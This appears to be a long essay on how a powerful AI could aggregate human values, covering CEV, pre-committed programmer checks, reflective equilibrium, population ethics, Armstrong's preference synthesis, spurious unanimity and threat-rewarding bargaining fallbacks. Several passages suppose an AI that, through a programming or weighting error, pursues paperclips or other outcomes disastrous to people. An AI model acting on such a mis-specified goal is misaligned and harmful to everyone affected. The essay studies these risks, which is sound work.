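Arbital illustrates the underlying conflict with an example in which the ancient Greeks have to program a very powerful AI. If they gave it their own values directly, it would promote glorious deaths in battle. They could more modestly write a version of CEV instead. If they looked at the result before running it, they might be horrified by how few glorious deaths it contained and change it. If they refused to look, they might miss a programming error that would turn the world into paperclips.

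To debug a procedure, programmers need to see what it does, but looking also tempts them to keep changing it until it gives the answers they like. Arbital calls this temptation a moral hazard. An election official who finds a box of uncounted ballots has discovered a real mistake, whoever benefits from it. But if she searches for missing boxes only when her favourite candidate is behind, her corrections will tend to help that candidate, even though each is justified. She can avoid this bias by deciding beforehand when to search. The Greeks could likewise decide what would count as a programming error before they looked at the result, though they would probably not anticipate every error.

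Yudkowsky asks what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers who were building such an AI and honestly feared making a mistake. He would tell them to extrapolate everyone's wishes and not to check that humanity had chosen Islam. He thinks he should follow the same advice, so he tries to resist the temptation to check for his own favourite outcome.

Restricting what the judge can communicate also helps. Arbital suggests that one person could look at the result and answer only yes or no, perhaps in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is no. The programmers would then learn that something was wrong but not what, so they couldn't adjust the procedure to suit their tastes or use the judge's observations to repair it.

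Arbital has a more elaborate proposal in case most people turn out to be selfish. The AI would first work out what everyone's extrapolated wishes recommend. The extrapolated selves of those who contributed to the project would then vote on whether to allow the whole result. They would judge only whether it was too horrible to allow, not whether they would prefer something else. If they rejected it, the AI would repeat the calculation without any parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would disregard everyone else if they had the power. The contributors' extrapolated selves would vote again, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. Arbital argues that anyone left out at the second stage would have no fair complaint, since they would have done the same to others.

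This gives the contributors less room for favouritism than a detailed review would. But their extrapolated selves come from the same kind of calculation as the result they are judging. If the programmers have misunderstood what it is for a person to "know more", the mistake will affect both, and the check will not reliably catch it. A living Greek would notice if the result were a world full of paperclips, but he might also veto a good future because it lacked glorious deaths.

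## The view that methods and verdicts should be adjusted to each other

A Greek who recoils from a future with few glorious deaths could doubt either the method that recommended it or his taste for glorious deaths. On this view, he should adjust the two to each other until they fit, without deciding in advance which to trust. Philosophers call the resulting state reflective equilibrium. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the search for it as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy.

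### Working back and forth

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the procedure for rules of reasoning. We change a rule if it leads to a conclusion we can't accept, and we drop a conclusion if it breaks a rule we aren't willing to change.

For example, Leo accepts the rule that if he may believe each of several claims, he may believe all of them together. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, he may believe of each ticket that it will lose. By his rule, he may then believe that every ticket will lose. He knows that is false, so he gives up the rule. In another case, after a coin lands heads five times, Leo feels that tails is due. This time he keeps the rule that one toss doesn't affect the next, and ignores the feeling.

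Rawls applied the procedure to morality. It starts from considered judgements, the ones people make when they are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also set aside hesitant judgements, which is more controversial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who sees some appeal in equality and liberty but has little confidence in them. If he discards his hesitant judgements, he loses the ones most likely to correct the rest.

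The next step is to look for principles that account for the judgements, and to revise one or the other where they conflict. Someone who makes only small changes to her first judgements reaches a *narrow* equilibrium, which is little more than an orderly statement of her original views. To reach a *wide* one, she must also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and her relevant beliefs about psychology, economics and other subjects. Norman Daniels, who developed the idea after Rawls, described the aim as a fit among considered judgements, principles and background theories. According to Daniels's earlier entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the beliefs must be consistent, and some must also support or explain others.

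On this view, everything is open to revision. Rawls called even our firmest convictions "provisional fixed points", and he doubted that anyone could consider every principle and argument.

An aggregation method is one of the principles to be tested against judgements, which include people's reactions to the method's verdicts. Someone who holds that the Borda count settles what is best can therefore treat a winner she finds appalling as a reason to doubt the method. Her reaction does not thereby become the real standard, because a good argument might still persuade her to withdraw it.

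### Adding and averaging welfare

Suppose Maya thinks one population is better than another if it contains more total welfare. On her scale, a life at level 80 is excellent, a life at level 1 is barely worth living, and a life below 0 is worse than no life.

| Population | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 80 | 800 billion | 80 |
| Z | 1,000 billion | 1 | 1,000 billion | 1 |

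Maya's method ranks Z above A. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit called this kind of result the repugnant conclusion. For any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, adding up welfare implies that some much larger population whose members have lives barely worth living would be better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* points out that this is a problem for anyone who thinks welfare matters when other things are equal, not only for utilitarians.

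Maya could switch to averages, which put A ahead by 80 to 1. But suppose that ten people exist, all at level −20, and that someone could create ten more at level −10. The average would become

(10 × −20 + 10 × −10) / 20 = −15

which is higher than −20. So if the average is what matters, creating ten more people who would be better off not existing is an improvement, though it helps nobody. Parfit had a more extreme example, in which one person's life of constant torture is worse than a population of millions whose lives are almost as bad.

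### Three ways to respond

Maya could accept that Z is better. Torbjörn Tännsjö and Nils Holtug argue that the reasons for accepting it outweigh our reaction against it. One such reason is Parfit's mere addition argument, which doesn't assume that welfare should be added up. Adding ten billion people at level 40 to population A, without affecting anyone else, doesn't seem to make things worse. If all 20 billion people were then at level 65 instead, welfare would be more equal and the average would rise from 60 to 65, which seems better. It appears to follow that 20 billion people at 65 are better than ten billion at 80, and that by repeating the two steps we eventually reach a population like Z.

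Others try to explain the reaction away. J. L. Mackie and Jesper Ryberg suggested that we picture life in Z as worse than it is, when it might not be very different from a normal privileged life. Tännsjö and John Broome suggested that we can't imagine such large numbers of people. Parfit (2016) replied in *Can we avoid the repugnant conclusion?* that we can still understand the belief that no number of such lives would be better. Doubts about large numbers also don't help a defender of averaging, because the example that troubles averaging has only 20 people. The judgement against averaging therefore seems safer than the judgement against Z.

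Maya could instead look for a better method. Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson defend subtracting a fixed amount, the critical level, from each person's welfare before adding. With a critical level of 10, population A scores 10 billion × 70 = 700 billion, and Z scores 1,000 billion × −9 = −9,000 billion. But adding 100 people at level 5, whose lives are worth living, lowers the score by 500, while adding ten people at −20 lowers it by 300. The method therefore implies that adding the ten miserable people is better than adding the 100, which Gustaf Arrhenius calls the Sadistic Conclusion.

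Thomas Hurka and Yew-Kwang Ng explored methods on which extra lives count for less as the population grows. Suppose we multiply the average by the number of people, but the second billion count half as much as the first, the third half as much as the second, and so on. However many people there are, they never count as more than 2 billion. Z then scores less than 2 billion, and A scores almost 160 billion. Ng's version also leads to the Sadistic Conclusion, because adding a few miserable lives can lower a high average less than adding many mediocre ones.

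The third response is to keep adding up welfare but change what counts as welfare. Parfit suggested that as we move from A to Z, the best things in life disappear. Mozart's music is lost first, then Haydn's, then Venice, until only "muzak and potatoes" are left. If no amount of muzak and potatoes can make up for what was lost, Z contains less welfare than A, however many people live in it. James Griffin also defended the idea that some goods are superior in this way, and Parfit still defended a strong form of it in 2016. *Totalism without Repugnance* (Nebel 2022) similarly keeps totals but gives welfare a different structure.

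Arrhenius objects that we could arrange days in a long series, each only slightly worse than the one before, perhaps by a pinprick. If some number of the best days is better than any number of the worst, then somewhere in the series some number of one kind of day is better than any number of the next kind. It is hard to believe that a pinprick could make so much difference.

The argument can also become circular. Daniels required background theories to rest partly on judgements that aren't already supporting the principle. If Maya thinks that nothing can make up for losing Mozart only because this keeps Z below A, her theory of welfare gives her no new reason to prefer A. She would have a better reason if she also thought that, in her own life, no number of extra years of muzak and potatoes could make up for losing everything else.

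All three responses have drawbacks. Arrhenius has proved that no theory can satisfy certain sets of plausible conditions on how to rank populations, and it is surprisingly hard to avoid the repugnant conclusion without accepting others that are very counterintuitive, according to Arrhenius and Andersson's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2022). In *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (2021), a group of economists and philosophers agreed that a theory needn't avoid the conclusion to be acceptable. Some members think the conclusion is true, while others think it makes no sense. The group treats the judgement that the conclusion is unacceptable as open to revision too.

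### Armstrong's synthesis of preferences

Stuart Armstrong, who helped prove how little Nora's behaviour reveals about what she wants, would rather keep much of the conflict than remove it. He wants an AI to combine a person's contradictory preferences into one overall ranking, a process he calls synthesis. In the Future of Life Institute podcast *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he said this ranking is built from partial preferences. For example, someone who would like to take a friend to the cinema pictures the film, herself, the friend either there or absent, and almost nothing else.

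Each preference gets a weight according to how strongly the person holds it. People also have preferences about their own preferences, which can raise or lower these weights. Armstrong's example in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* is a person who likes bacon but wants to be slim. Suppose his wish to be slim has a weight of 0.5. He also has an attitude with a weight of 0.8, that he shouldn't worry about his weight, and it counts against the wish at a rate of one half. In a simplified version of Armstrong's calculation, the wish falls to

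0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1

If he disapproved more strongly of the wish to be slim, its weight would fall no lower than zero, because someone who doesn't care about being slim needn't want to be fat.

Armstrong asks only that the final ranking be adequate. It must not lead to results that are disastrous by the person's current values. Any strong preference, including a preference about preferences, must also strongly influence the ranking unless the person's other values strongly conflict with it.

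He has applied the method to someone who has hardly thought about population ethics. She is vaguely drawn to adding up welfare, cares about equality, likes simple theories, and remembers many good and bad lives from history and fiction. The AI predicts that she would accept the logic of the mere addition argument but dislike the repugnant conclusion. It therefore gives total welfare some extra weight while keeping equality and her examples.

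Suppose, for example, that the extra weight raises the weight of total welfare to 0.4, while her examples have a weight of 0.5. On each of these, the best population on the list scores 1 and the worst scores 0. Equality doesn't matter here, since everyone within a population is equally well off.

| Population | Total welfare (weight 0.4) | Her examples (weight 0.5) | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
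| A: 10 billion at 80 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| M: 30 billion at 30 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Z: 1,000 billion at 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 |

M wins, although it has neither the highest total nor the highest average.

Armstrong is very reluctant to discard any preference completely. A weak preference will rarely affect a decision, so keeping it does little harm, while an AI with too simple a goal might destroy something people care about. One critic replied that keeping everything is also dangerous. If an AI adds up 1,000 preferences that should each score between 0 and 1, and a mistake lets one of them score a million for making paperclips, the AI will make paperclips. Armstrong agreed that keeping every preference isn't enough to make the result safe, and thought a rule that gives more influence to the least satisfied preferences would be better than a sum.

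He doesn't aim at reflective equilibrium, because he thinks it is too easy to reach with very simple preferences, or none. This worry applies mainly to people who value coherence above everything else. Maya could make her views consistent by ceasing to care about welfare, but the arguments about A and Z give her no reason to. Catherine Elgin, another defender of reflective equilibrium, holds that people shouldn't give up their initial commitments without a reason.

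### Whether judgements about cases are prejudice

Peter Singer thinks that reflective equilibrium gives too much authority to judgements about cases. Many people think it wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop a trolley from killing five others, but permissible to divert the trolley onto a track where it will kill one. Joshua Greene and his colleagues found more activity in brain areas associated with emotion when people considered cases like the footbridge. Singer explains this by noting that our ancestors could kill at close quarters for a million years, while diverting a trolley has been a way to kill for only a century or two. He thinks that difference has no moral importance, so our different reactions shouldn't guide us. Richard Brandt similarly objected that being confident in a moral belief doesn't make it credible.

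Folke Tersman replies that people seeking a wide equilibrium can take Singer's argument into account and drop whichever judgements it discredits. The argument itself depends on the judgement that it doesn't matter how long a way of killing has existed. This judgement is very plausible, but by relying on it Singer is using some moral judgements to criticise others, which is what the procedure recommends. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, adds that people can remove enough bias by checking their judgements against background theories and other people's beliefs.

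That depends on whom they consult. If everyone Maya talks to and all the writers she reads share her prejudice, she may never find a reason to doubt it.

Prejudice is a greater difficulty for synthesis, because Armstrong wants to keep preferences that a philosopher might discard. He would let a person's disapproval of her own prejudice reduce its weight, sometimes to zero, but she may be proud of it. He is less accommodating when combining different people's preferences. He told the Future of Life Institute that wanting your opponent to lose at chess is fine, but wanting someone to be dropped slowly into boiling acid isn't. He changes the method here because of what it would otherwise recommend.

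### Which side should yield

If Maya rejects adding because of Z, and her friend Omar accepts Z because of the mere addition argument, both may be following the procedure correctly. The procedure has no rule for whether to give up a principle or a judgement about a case when the two conflict. Singer calls the wide version "close to vacuous", since its defenders respond to any criticism by adding it to the things to consider. Joseph Raz complained that it only sends us back to the usual philosophical arguments.

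T. M. Scanlon thinks this charge is largely correct but less damaging than it sounds. The procedure still rules out deciding beforehand that one kind of judgement is beyond challenge, or that another kind doesn't count. Omar would break this rule if he refused to let any verdict count against adding, and Maya would if she refused to consider the mere addition argument.

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Daniels adds that the best equilibrium is the one whose parts, taken together, are most credible to the person who holds them. This suggests giving up whatever you are least sure of. The mere addition argument needs three claims: adding worthwhile lives doesn't make things worse, a more equal population with a higher average is better, and if an outcome is better than A, anything better than that outcome is also better than A. If Maya is surer of all three than that A is better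 than Z, she should accept Z. Someone who favours averages would give up the first claim, and Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have considered giving up the third. The advice is useful, but it can't settle the disagreement between Maya and Omar if they are sure of different things.

The procedure is harder still to apply to a group, because Rawls and Daniels designed it for one person. In their work on social disadvantage, Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit interviewed disadvantaged people and those who provide services to them, and revised their theory in response. Alice Baderin suggests using the public's judgements about particular cases but not their theories, because many people have no theories. But the philosopher would still do the adjusting and could overrule the public.

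### Choosing the weights

Armstrong's synthesis lets every preference keep some influence, which seems to avoid the question of which side should yield. It still requires someone to decide how to compare preferences measured on different scales. In the table, each scale runs from the worst population on the list to the best. Suppose we add a population of 10,000 billion people at level 1, which her examples also score at 0. The new population has by far the largest total, so M's score for total welfare falls from 0.5 to about 0.01, and its combined score falls to 0.40. A still scores 0.50, so adding a population that itself comes second to last changes the winner from M to A. The Borda count has the same weakness, since its winner can change when a losing candidate withdraws.

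Armstrong told the Future of Life Institute that he had failed to find an intrinsically good way to put preferences on a common scale, though he considers several acceptable. His other default rules are also choices, and a person with strong views about how to combine her preferences can override these rules. But Armstrong still has to decide how strong those views must be.

Armstrong argues that such choices needn't matter much, even if they greatly change the outcome. Suppose someone is torn between total and average welfare. An AI that weighted them 50–50 might create a very different world from one that weighted them 45–55, and each world might score very badly under the other AI's weighting. But a person who favours the two about equally has no reason to think 50–50 is right and 45–55 is a disaster. If the AIs also account for all her other preferences, he expects her to find both worlds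 acceptable.

This is plausible for A and M, which are full of people with good lives. It would be less plausible if a small change in the weights led to Z. Armstrong would count that change as a failure if the result were disastrous by her current values. So he too tests the method against judgements about its verdicts, but he stops adjusting sooner than Rawls would.

A person's reaction to the result could also be misleading. Armstrong expects most people to reject any account of their values that a machine gives them, because they dislike being told what their values are. If he is right, he can't treat a rejection as evidence against the weights until he knows what the person is objecting to.

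## Whether a rejected outcome is the fault of the method or of the values fed into it

Someone who rejects a machine's account of her values may think the machine got her wants wrong, or that it got them right but combined them badly. Anyone who rejects a verdict can look for the error by trying another method on the same inputs, then the original method on corrected inputs, and seeing which change gets rid of the verdict.

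### A test with two halves

Suppose Tess, Will and Zoe choose a restaurant by scoring each option from 0 to 10 and adding up the scores.

| Restaurant | Tess | Will | Zoe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi bar | 9 | 8 | 7 | 24 |
| Curry house | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

On the way to the sushi bar, Zoe learns that its kitchen uses peanut oil, and she is allergic to peanuts. All three now reject the verdict. Changing the method wouldn't have helped, because everyone scored the sushi bar higher, so a majority vote or the Borda count would also have picked it. But if Zoe corrects her 7 to a 0, the sushi bar's total falls to 17 and the curry house wins, so the fault was in the inputs.

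Now suppose Zoe knew about the oil all along and the friends decide by majority vote. The sushi bar wins two votes to one. Zoe's ballot is accurate, so she has nothing to correct. If the friends keep their opinions but add up scores instead, the curry house wins 18 to 17, so this time the fault seems to lie with the method.

Both halves of the test need a restriction. A new method needs some support besides its result in the case at hand, because otherwise a critic who disliked the choice of sushi could simply adopt the rule "always go to the curry house". A correction to the inputs has to make them describe people's values more accurately. If the friends crossed out Tess's 9 because it was inconvenient, they would be changing the method, even though they had only edited the numbers.

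Sometimes either change works, and then the test doesn't show whether the method or the values are to blame. If neither works, the people who rejected the verdict may need to reconsider it, or all the available options may be bad.

### Two men who both want a duel

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Each values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and losing, which is fatal, at −5. A man who thinks he has a chance *p* of winning expects

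p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 6p − 5

from the duel, so he wants to fight if *p* is more than 5/6, or about 83 per cent. If each is 90 per cent sure that he will win, each expects to gain 0.4, and both prefer fighting to staying in bed.

The Pareto principle, Arrow's condition that a group should respect unanimous preferences, favours the duel. Majority voting, dictatorship by either man, and adding up what the two men expect to gain all favour it too.

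But their beliefs can't both be accurate, since their chances of winning would add up to 180 per cent. Here is what each would expect if they agreed about the first man's chance.

| First man's chance of winning | First man expects | Second man expects | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | −4.4 | 0.4 | −4 |
| 50 per cent | −2 | −2 | −4 |
| 90 per cent | 0.4 | −4.4 | −4 |

The sum is −4 whatever chance they agree on, because one man will gain 1 and the other will lose 5. At least one of them would therefore want to call off the duel. Correcting their beliefs removes the verdict, and our reason for correcting them doesn't depend on disliking duels.

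Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls it "spurious unanimity" when people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. The duellists disagree about which result would be good and which is likely, and the two disagreements cancel out. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society can't justify the duel by pointing out that both men want it, not that the duel shouldn't take place.

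Changing the method can also remove the verdict. Howard Raiffa thought that when a panel of experts disagrees about both probabilities and values, the two should be averaged separately. For the duellists, this gives each man a 50 per cent chance of winning. The average value of either result is (1 − 5) / 2 = −2, which is worse than not fighting. But this method avoids the verdict by replacing each man's belief with a more moderate one before it evaluates the duel. Since it corrects the inputs, it gives us little reason to blame anything other than the inputs.

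Gilboa and colleagues give a more principled argument for averaging. They require society to be indifferent between two options if everybody is, but only when everybody agrees on the relevant probabilities. In their model, society satisfies this restricted Pareto principle exactly when its probabilities are a weighted combination of people's probabilities and its utilities are a weighted combination of their utilities. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) recounts earlier proofs that the unrestricted principle leads to dictatorship when people who maximise expected utility have different beliefs.

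Some welfare economists apply the Pareto principle only to final outcomes, after removing uncertainty. The duellists never agree about those, since each prefers the outcome in which the other dies. But critics reply that outcomes are rarely final. The winner of the duel might hang for murder, and people can disagree about how likely that is too.

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, defend correcting people's beliefs but not their tastes, because tastes can't be wrong, but when beliefs are incompatible at least one of them must be. They would respect a unanimous preference only if some single belief could justify it for everyone. Two children who swap an apple for a pear pass this test, because they differ only in what they like. The duellists fail it, because a single belief would have to put the first man's chance of winning both above 5/6 and below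 1/6.

People can consider the same range of beliefs reasonable and still agree spuriously. The duellists could both put the first man's chance between 10 and 90 per cent, and both still want to fight because each acts on the figure that suits him. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses two politicians whose agreement is spurious even though they share a set of beliefs in this way.

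People can also agree on a voting method for conflicting reasons. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters support an amendment and others oppose it, and each side believes that more than two thirds of the electorate shares its view. Everyone therefore supports a two-thirds rule, expecting to win. At least one side is wrong, so their agreement isn't much evidence in the rule's favour.

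### When agreement is evidence

Nobody in Mongin's examples is irrational. In one of them, a poor country with old crafts and gentle farming could build a bridge to a richer neighbour. One group expects the bridge to sweep away the traditional way of life and welcomes that change. Everyone else thinks the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businessmen, so they expect the bridge to make life a little easier and leave the traditions alone. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if the people want it. Mongin thinks their agreement on the bridge gives the organisation no reason to build it, and this seems right, since at least one group has made a bad forecast.

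He also considers a version in which everybody knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. The "cynics" want only the first result, and the "sentimentalists" want only the second. Suppose each group values the result it likes at 3 and the other at −1. Both groups then gain 2 from the bridge and support it. Mongin still calls their unanimity spurious, because an observer who wanted a reason to build the bridge would have to choose between their reasons.

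This is harder to accept because no forecast is mistaken, and most methods of combining what the groups want would lead to the bridge being built. A couple might buy a house because he likes the garden and she likes the short commute, though he would rather live further from town and she hates gardening. Their reasons conflict, but each is better off on balance and will still think so after moving in, whereas at most one of the duellists will think so after the duel.

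People's beliefs can also mislead when they agree. Mongin describes an urn in which a few of the balls, say 10 per cent, are white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. An observer then asks each how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, meaning none or two. Someone who drew a white ball knows that the total is even only if the other person did too, so she says 10 per cent. Someone who drew a black ball says 90 per cent.

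If both people say there is a 10 per cent chance that the number is even, an observer who averages their answers gets 10 per cent. But both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even. The observer could avoid the mistake by changing the method, using the same answers to work out what each person must have seen. She could also keep averaging but let the two hear each other's answers first, since both would then say 100 per cent. Both people judged their own evidence correctly, but averaging was a bad way to combine their answers when they hadn't shared what they knew.

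The restricted Pareto principle can go wrong in a similar way. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) discusses what Mongin and Marcus Pivato call complementary ignorance. Suppose three horses are in a race. Hal knows the first can't win, and Ivy knows the second can't.

| | First horse | Second horse | Third horse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's probabilities | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Ivy's probabilities | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
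| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Both would rather bet that one of the first two horses will win than bet on the third, and they agree that the chances are 60 and 40 per cent respectively. So the restricted principle applies, and it favours the first bet. But together they know that the third horse must win, so that bet will lose.

Multiplying their probabilities instead of adding them gives the right answer here, because a zero from either person rules a horse out. It wouldn't help with the urn, where nobody assigns a probability of zero. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) points out that a planner who knew enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted principle would already know enough to pool their private information. She could then correct the inputs before combining them.

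### A fallback that rewards threats

One version of CEV has a flaw that doesn't come from mistaken beliefs. Arbital suggests that extrapolated wishes could be combined by something like the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which moral theories bargain and each can use more of its limited influence on the questions most important to it. Bargaining requires a fallback in case the parties fail to agree. According to a note Yudkowsky added in 2023, the fallback in Bostrom's original proposal is that everyone has a random chance of becoming dictator.

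The note credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing how dangerous this is. Suppose 1 per cent of people would use a dictatorship to create a hell for everyone else, worth −100 to each of the others. Anyone else would create a world worth +1 to them. If nothing happened at all, that would be worth 0. For an ordinary person, the fallback is worth

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = 0.99 − 1.00 = −0.01

Someone in the other 99 per cent would rather let the 1 per cent use all the world's resources as they liked, provided they did her no harm, than risk the fallback. The 1 per cent aren't bluffing, since Cederborg's argument concerns people who really do want the hell. How much they would get depends on the exact rules of the bargain, but the 99 per cent would have reason to concede almost everything.

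If *s* is the share of such people, the fallback is worth less than nothing to everyone else when

(1 − s) − 100s < 0

which means that *s* is more than 1/101, or about 0.99 per cent. The worse the hell, the fewer people it takes.

| Value of the hell to everyone else | Share needed |
|---|---|
| −10 | 1/11, or 9.1 per cent |
| −100 | 1/101, or 0.99 per cent |
| −1,000 | 1/1,001, or 0.1 per cent |

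In a population of eight billion, the last row amounts to about eight million people.

Yudkowsky agreed that this was "more-than-sufficient reason" to reject the fallback. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

Changing the method easily fixes this case. If the fallback is that nothing happens, an ordinary person can refuse any deal worth less than 0 to her, so the 1 per cent lose their threat. A majority vote would also defeat them. Some fallbacks favour people who are comfortable now, because they can hold out for a better deal than people who urgently need help. But that is a much smaller problem than handing the future to people who want to torture everyone.

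A defender of the original fallback might blame the inputs, arguing that perhaps nobody would want to create a hell if they knew more. This could be true of a man who wants heretics to suffer only because he thinks a god demands it. But correcting mistakes like his would have to bring the share below 1/101, or below 1/1,001 if the hell is bad enough, and some people may simply be cruel. If the defender treats every terrible result as proof that people's wishes were extrapolated badly, then no result could count against the bargaining procedure.

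The defender could also delete the cruel wishes, but this changes the method if people would still have those wishes after extrapolation. A proposal from online discussions of CEV also changes the method, by giving each person some influence over whether the AI adopts wishes about her. This would work against cruel wishes, since few people would approve of other people's plans to torment them. Supporters of the proposal don't consider the result a version of CEV, because it no longer simply does what a group wants.

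### Adding up welfare and tossing a coin

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for adding up people's utilities that doesn't assume utilitarianism. As *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) summarises it, if individuals and the social planner all have expected-utility preferences, the Pareto principle leads to a utilitarian evaluation.

In more detail, the theorem has these premises. Each person ranks lotteries by their expected utility, meaning the average of the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Society's ranking has the same form. Everybody accepts the same probabilities. If everybody is indifferent between two lotteries, so is society. It follows that society's utility for an outcome is

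W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking. Each *u* is one person's utility and each *w* is that person's weight. Stronger versions of the Pareto principle ensure that the weights are positive.

The premises don't let society give an option extra value for being equal. Suppose one option gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bo 0, and another gives Ann 0 and Bo 1. Tossing a coin between the two gives each an expected utility of ½. A third option gives each of them ½ for certain. Ann and Bo are both indifferent between this option and the toss, so society must be indifferent too. Society values the toss at the average of its values for the two unequal options, so it must value the equal option at that same average.

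Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), a LessWrong post, argued that Arrow's theorem might be one of the strongest objections to CEV, and a commenter replied that Harsanyi's theorem seemed more relevant. Yudkowsky then asked what would go wrong with adding everybody's utilities without rescaling them. Others answered that someone with enormous utilities could outweigh everyone else, and that people would have an incentive to become "utility monsters" of this kind. Yudkowsky suggested imagining an auction in which everybody has the same amount of money, perhaps to spend on preventing outcomes as well as on bringing them about. This would limit the influence of utility monsters, but somebody would have to choose the auction's rules.

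The economist Peter Diamond raised a different objection in 1967. Suppose Ann and Bo have the same fatal disease, and a doctor has one dose of the cure. Surviving is worth 1 to each and dying is worth 0.

| What the doctor does | Ann's chance | Bo's chance | Expected sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the dose to Ann | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the dose to Bo | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | ½ | ½ | 1 |

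The sum of utilities is the same whether the doctor gives the dose to Ann, gives it to Bo, or tosses a coin, but tossing the coin seems fairer because it gives both patients a chance. Adjusting the weights doesn't help, because the value of the toss is always halfway between the values of the other two options, so it can never be higher than both. If Ann's utility counts for more than Bo's, for example, the weighted sum is highest when the doctor gives her the dose.

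Diamond blamed the method, in particular the premise that society must rank lotteries by expected utility. We could keep Ann's and Bo's utilities the same but subtract, from the sum of their expected utilities, a tenth of the gap between their chances. Giving Ann the dose outright would then be worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, while the toss would still be worth 1. But if the doctor tosses the coin and Ann wins, giving her the dose is again worth 0.9 and another toss is worth 1. A doctor who applied the rule afresh after each toss would therefore never give the dose, and both patients would die.

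John Broome keeps the sum and changes the description of the outcomes. Bo dies whether he loses a fair toss or the doctor simply picks Ann, but in the second case he also suffers an unfairness. If that unfairness is worth −0.1 to him, giving Ann the dose outright is again worth 0.9 and the toss is worth 1. The doctor needn't toss twice, because after the first toss Bo has had his chance.

So the doctor can justify the toss either by changing the method or by correcting the inputs, and in this example both give the same numbers. Diamond and Broome can agree about what the doctor should do and still disagree about whether adding was the wrong method.

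### What limits redescription

Broome's reply could make adding too easy to defend. Suppose a defender of adding wants the sum to favour whichever patient's name comes first in the alphabet. She could claim that passing over that patient does them a harm worth −0.1. If she can add any harm or benefit to any outcome, she can make the sum agree with any ranking she likes. Adding would then rule nothing out, and she would need to know the right ranking before she could calculate the sum.

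Broome treats two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Being denied a fair chance is such a difference, while the order of the patients' names presumably isn't. The restriction is sensible, but adding up values doesn't determine which differences matter. The defender has to judge that separately, and people can disagree about that judgement too.

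A redescription should also apply in every similar case, which can make it expensive. Suppose a hospital has 100 pairs of patients like Ann and Bo. Without lotteries, it saves 100 people and treats 100 others unfairly, for a total of

100 − 100 × 0.1 = 90

If holding lotteries delayed treatment and only 91 people survived, the total would be 91, and by this method the hospital should hold them and let nine more people die. Someone who finds this appalling has to assign a smaller value to the harm of unfairness. But at 0.001 per person, the lotteries wouldn't justify even one extra death. A defender of adding can't set the value high to avoid one unacceptable result and low to avoid another.

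The doctor could also ask Bo. If Bo says in advance that he cares about having a fair chance, leaving that out would misdescribe his values, and Broome's reply corrects the inputs. If Bo says that he only wants to survive, the −0.1 doesn't describe what he values. Broome could still hold that unfairness is bad for Bo, just as a friend's secret betrayal may be bad for someone. But the figure would then come from a theory of what is good for people, and someone who thinks the toss is fairer could just as well put the fairness in the method.

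### Two theories and a burning hospital

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2025) adjusts how much weight each moral theory gets instead of redescribing outcomes. Its example is a small firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under blockade. The left room contains scarce insulin, the right room contains an unconscious patient, and the robot can put out only one fire.

The robot consults two theories, act utilitarianism and two-level utilitarianism. Under the second, it follows a rule where there is one and otherwise calculates consequences. It starts with 60 per cent confidence in act utilitarianism and 40 per cent in two-level utilitarianism.

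| | Left room | Right room |
|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarianism | 1 | 0 |
| Two-level utilitarianism | 4 | 3 |
| Weighted average | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The left room scores higher under both theories and in their average. But the robot has little computing power and its forecasts are unreliable, so Szabo and Modgil multiply the weight of any forecast-based evaluation by 0.1. Only two-level utilitarianism's score for the right room keeps its full weight, because it comes from a rule about saving lives wherever possible.

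They then rescale each room's weights to add up to 1. For the left room, both weights have shrunk equally, so they return to 0.6 and 0.4, and the score stays at 2.2. For the right room, the weights are now 0.06 and 0.4, which become about 0.13 and 0.87. The right room scores about 0.87 × 3 = 2.61, so the robot goes there, although both theories prefer the left. The method violates the Pareto principle here because it takes context into account.

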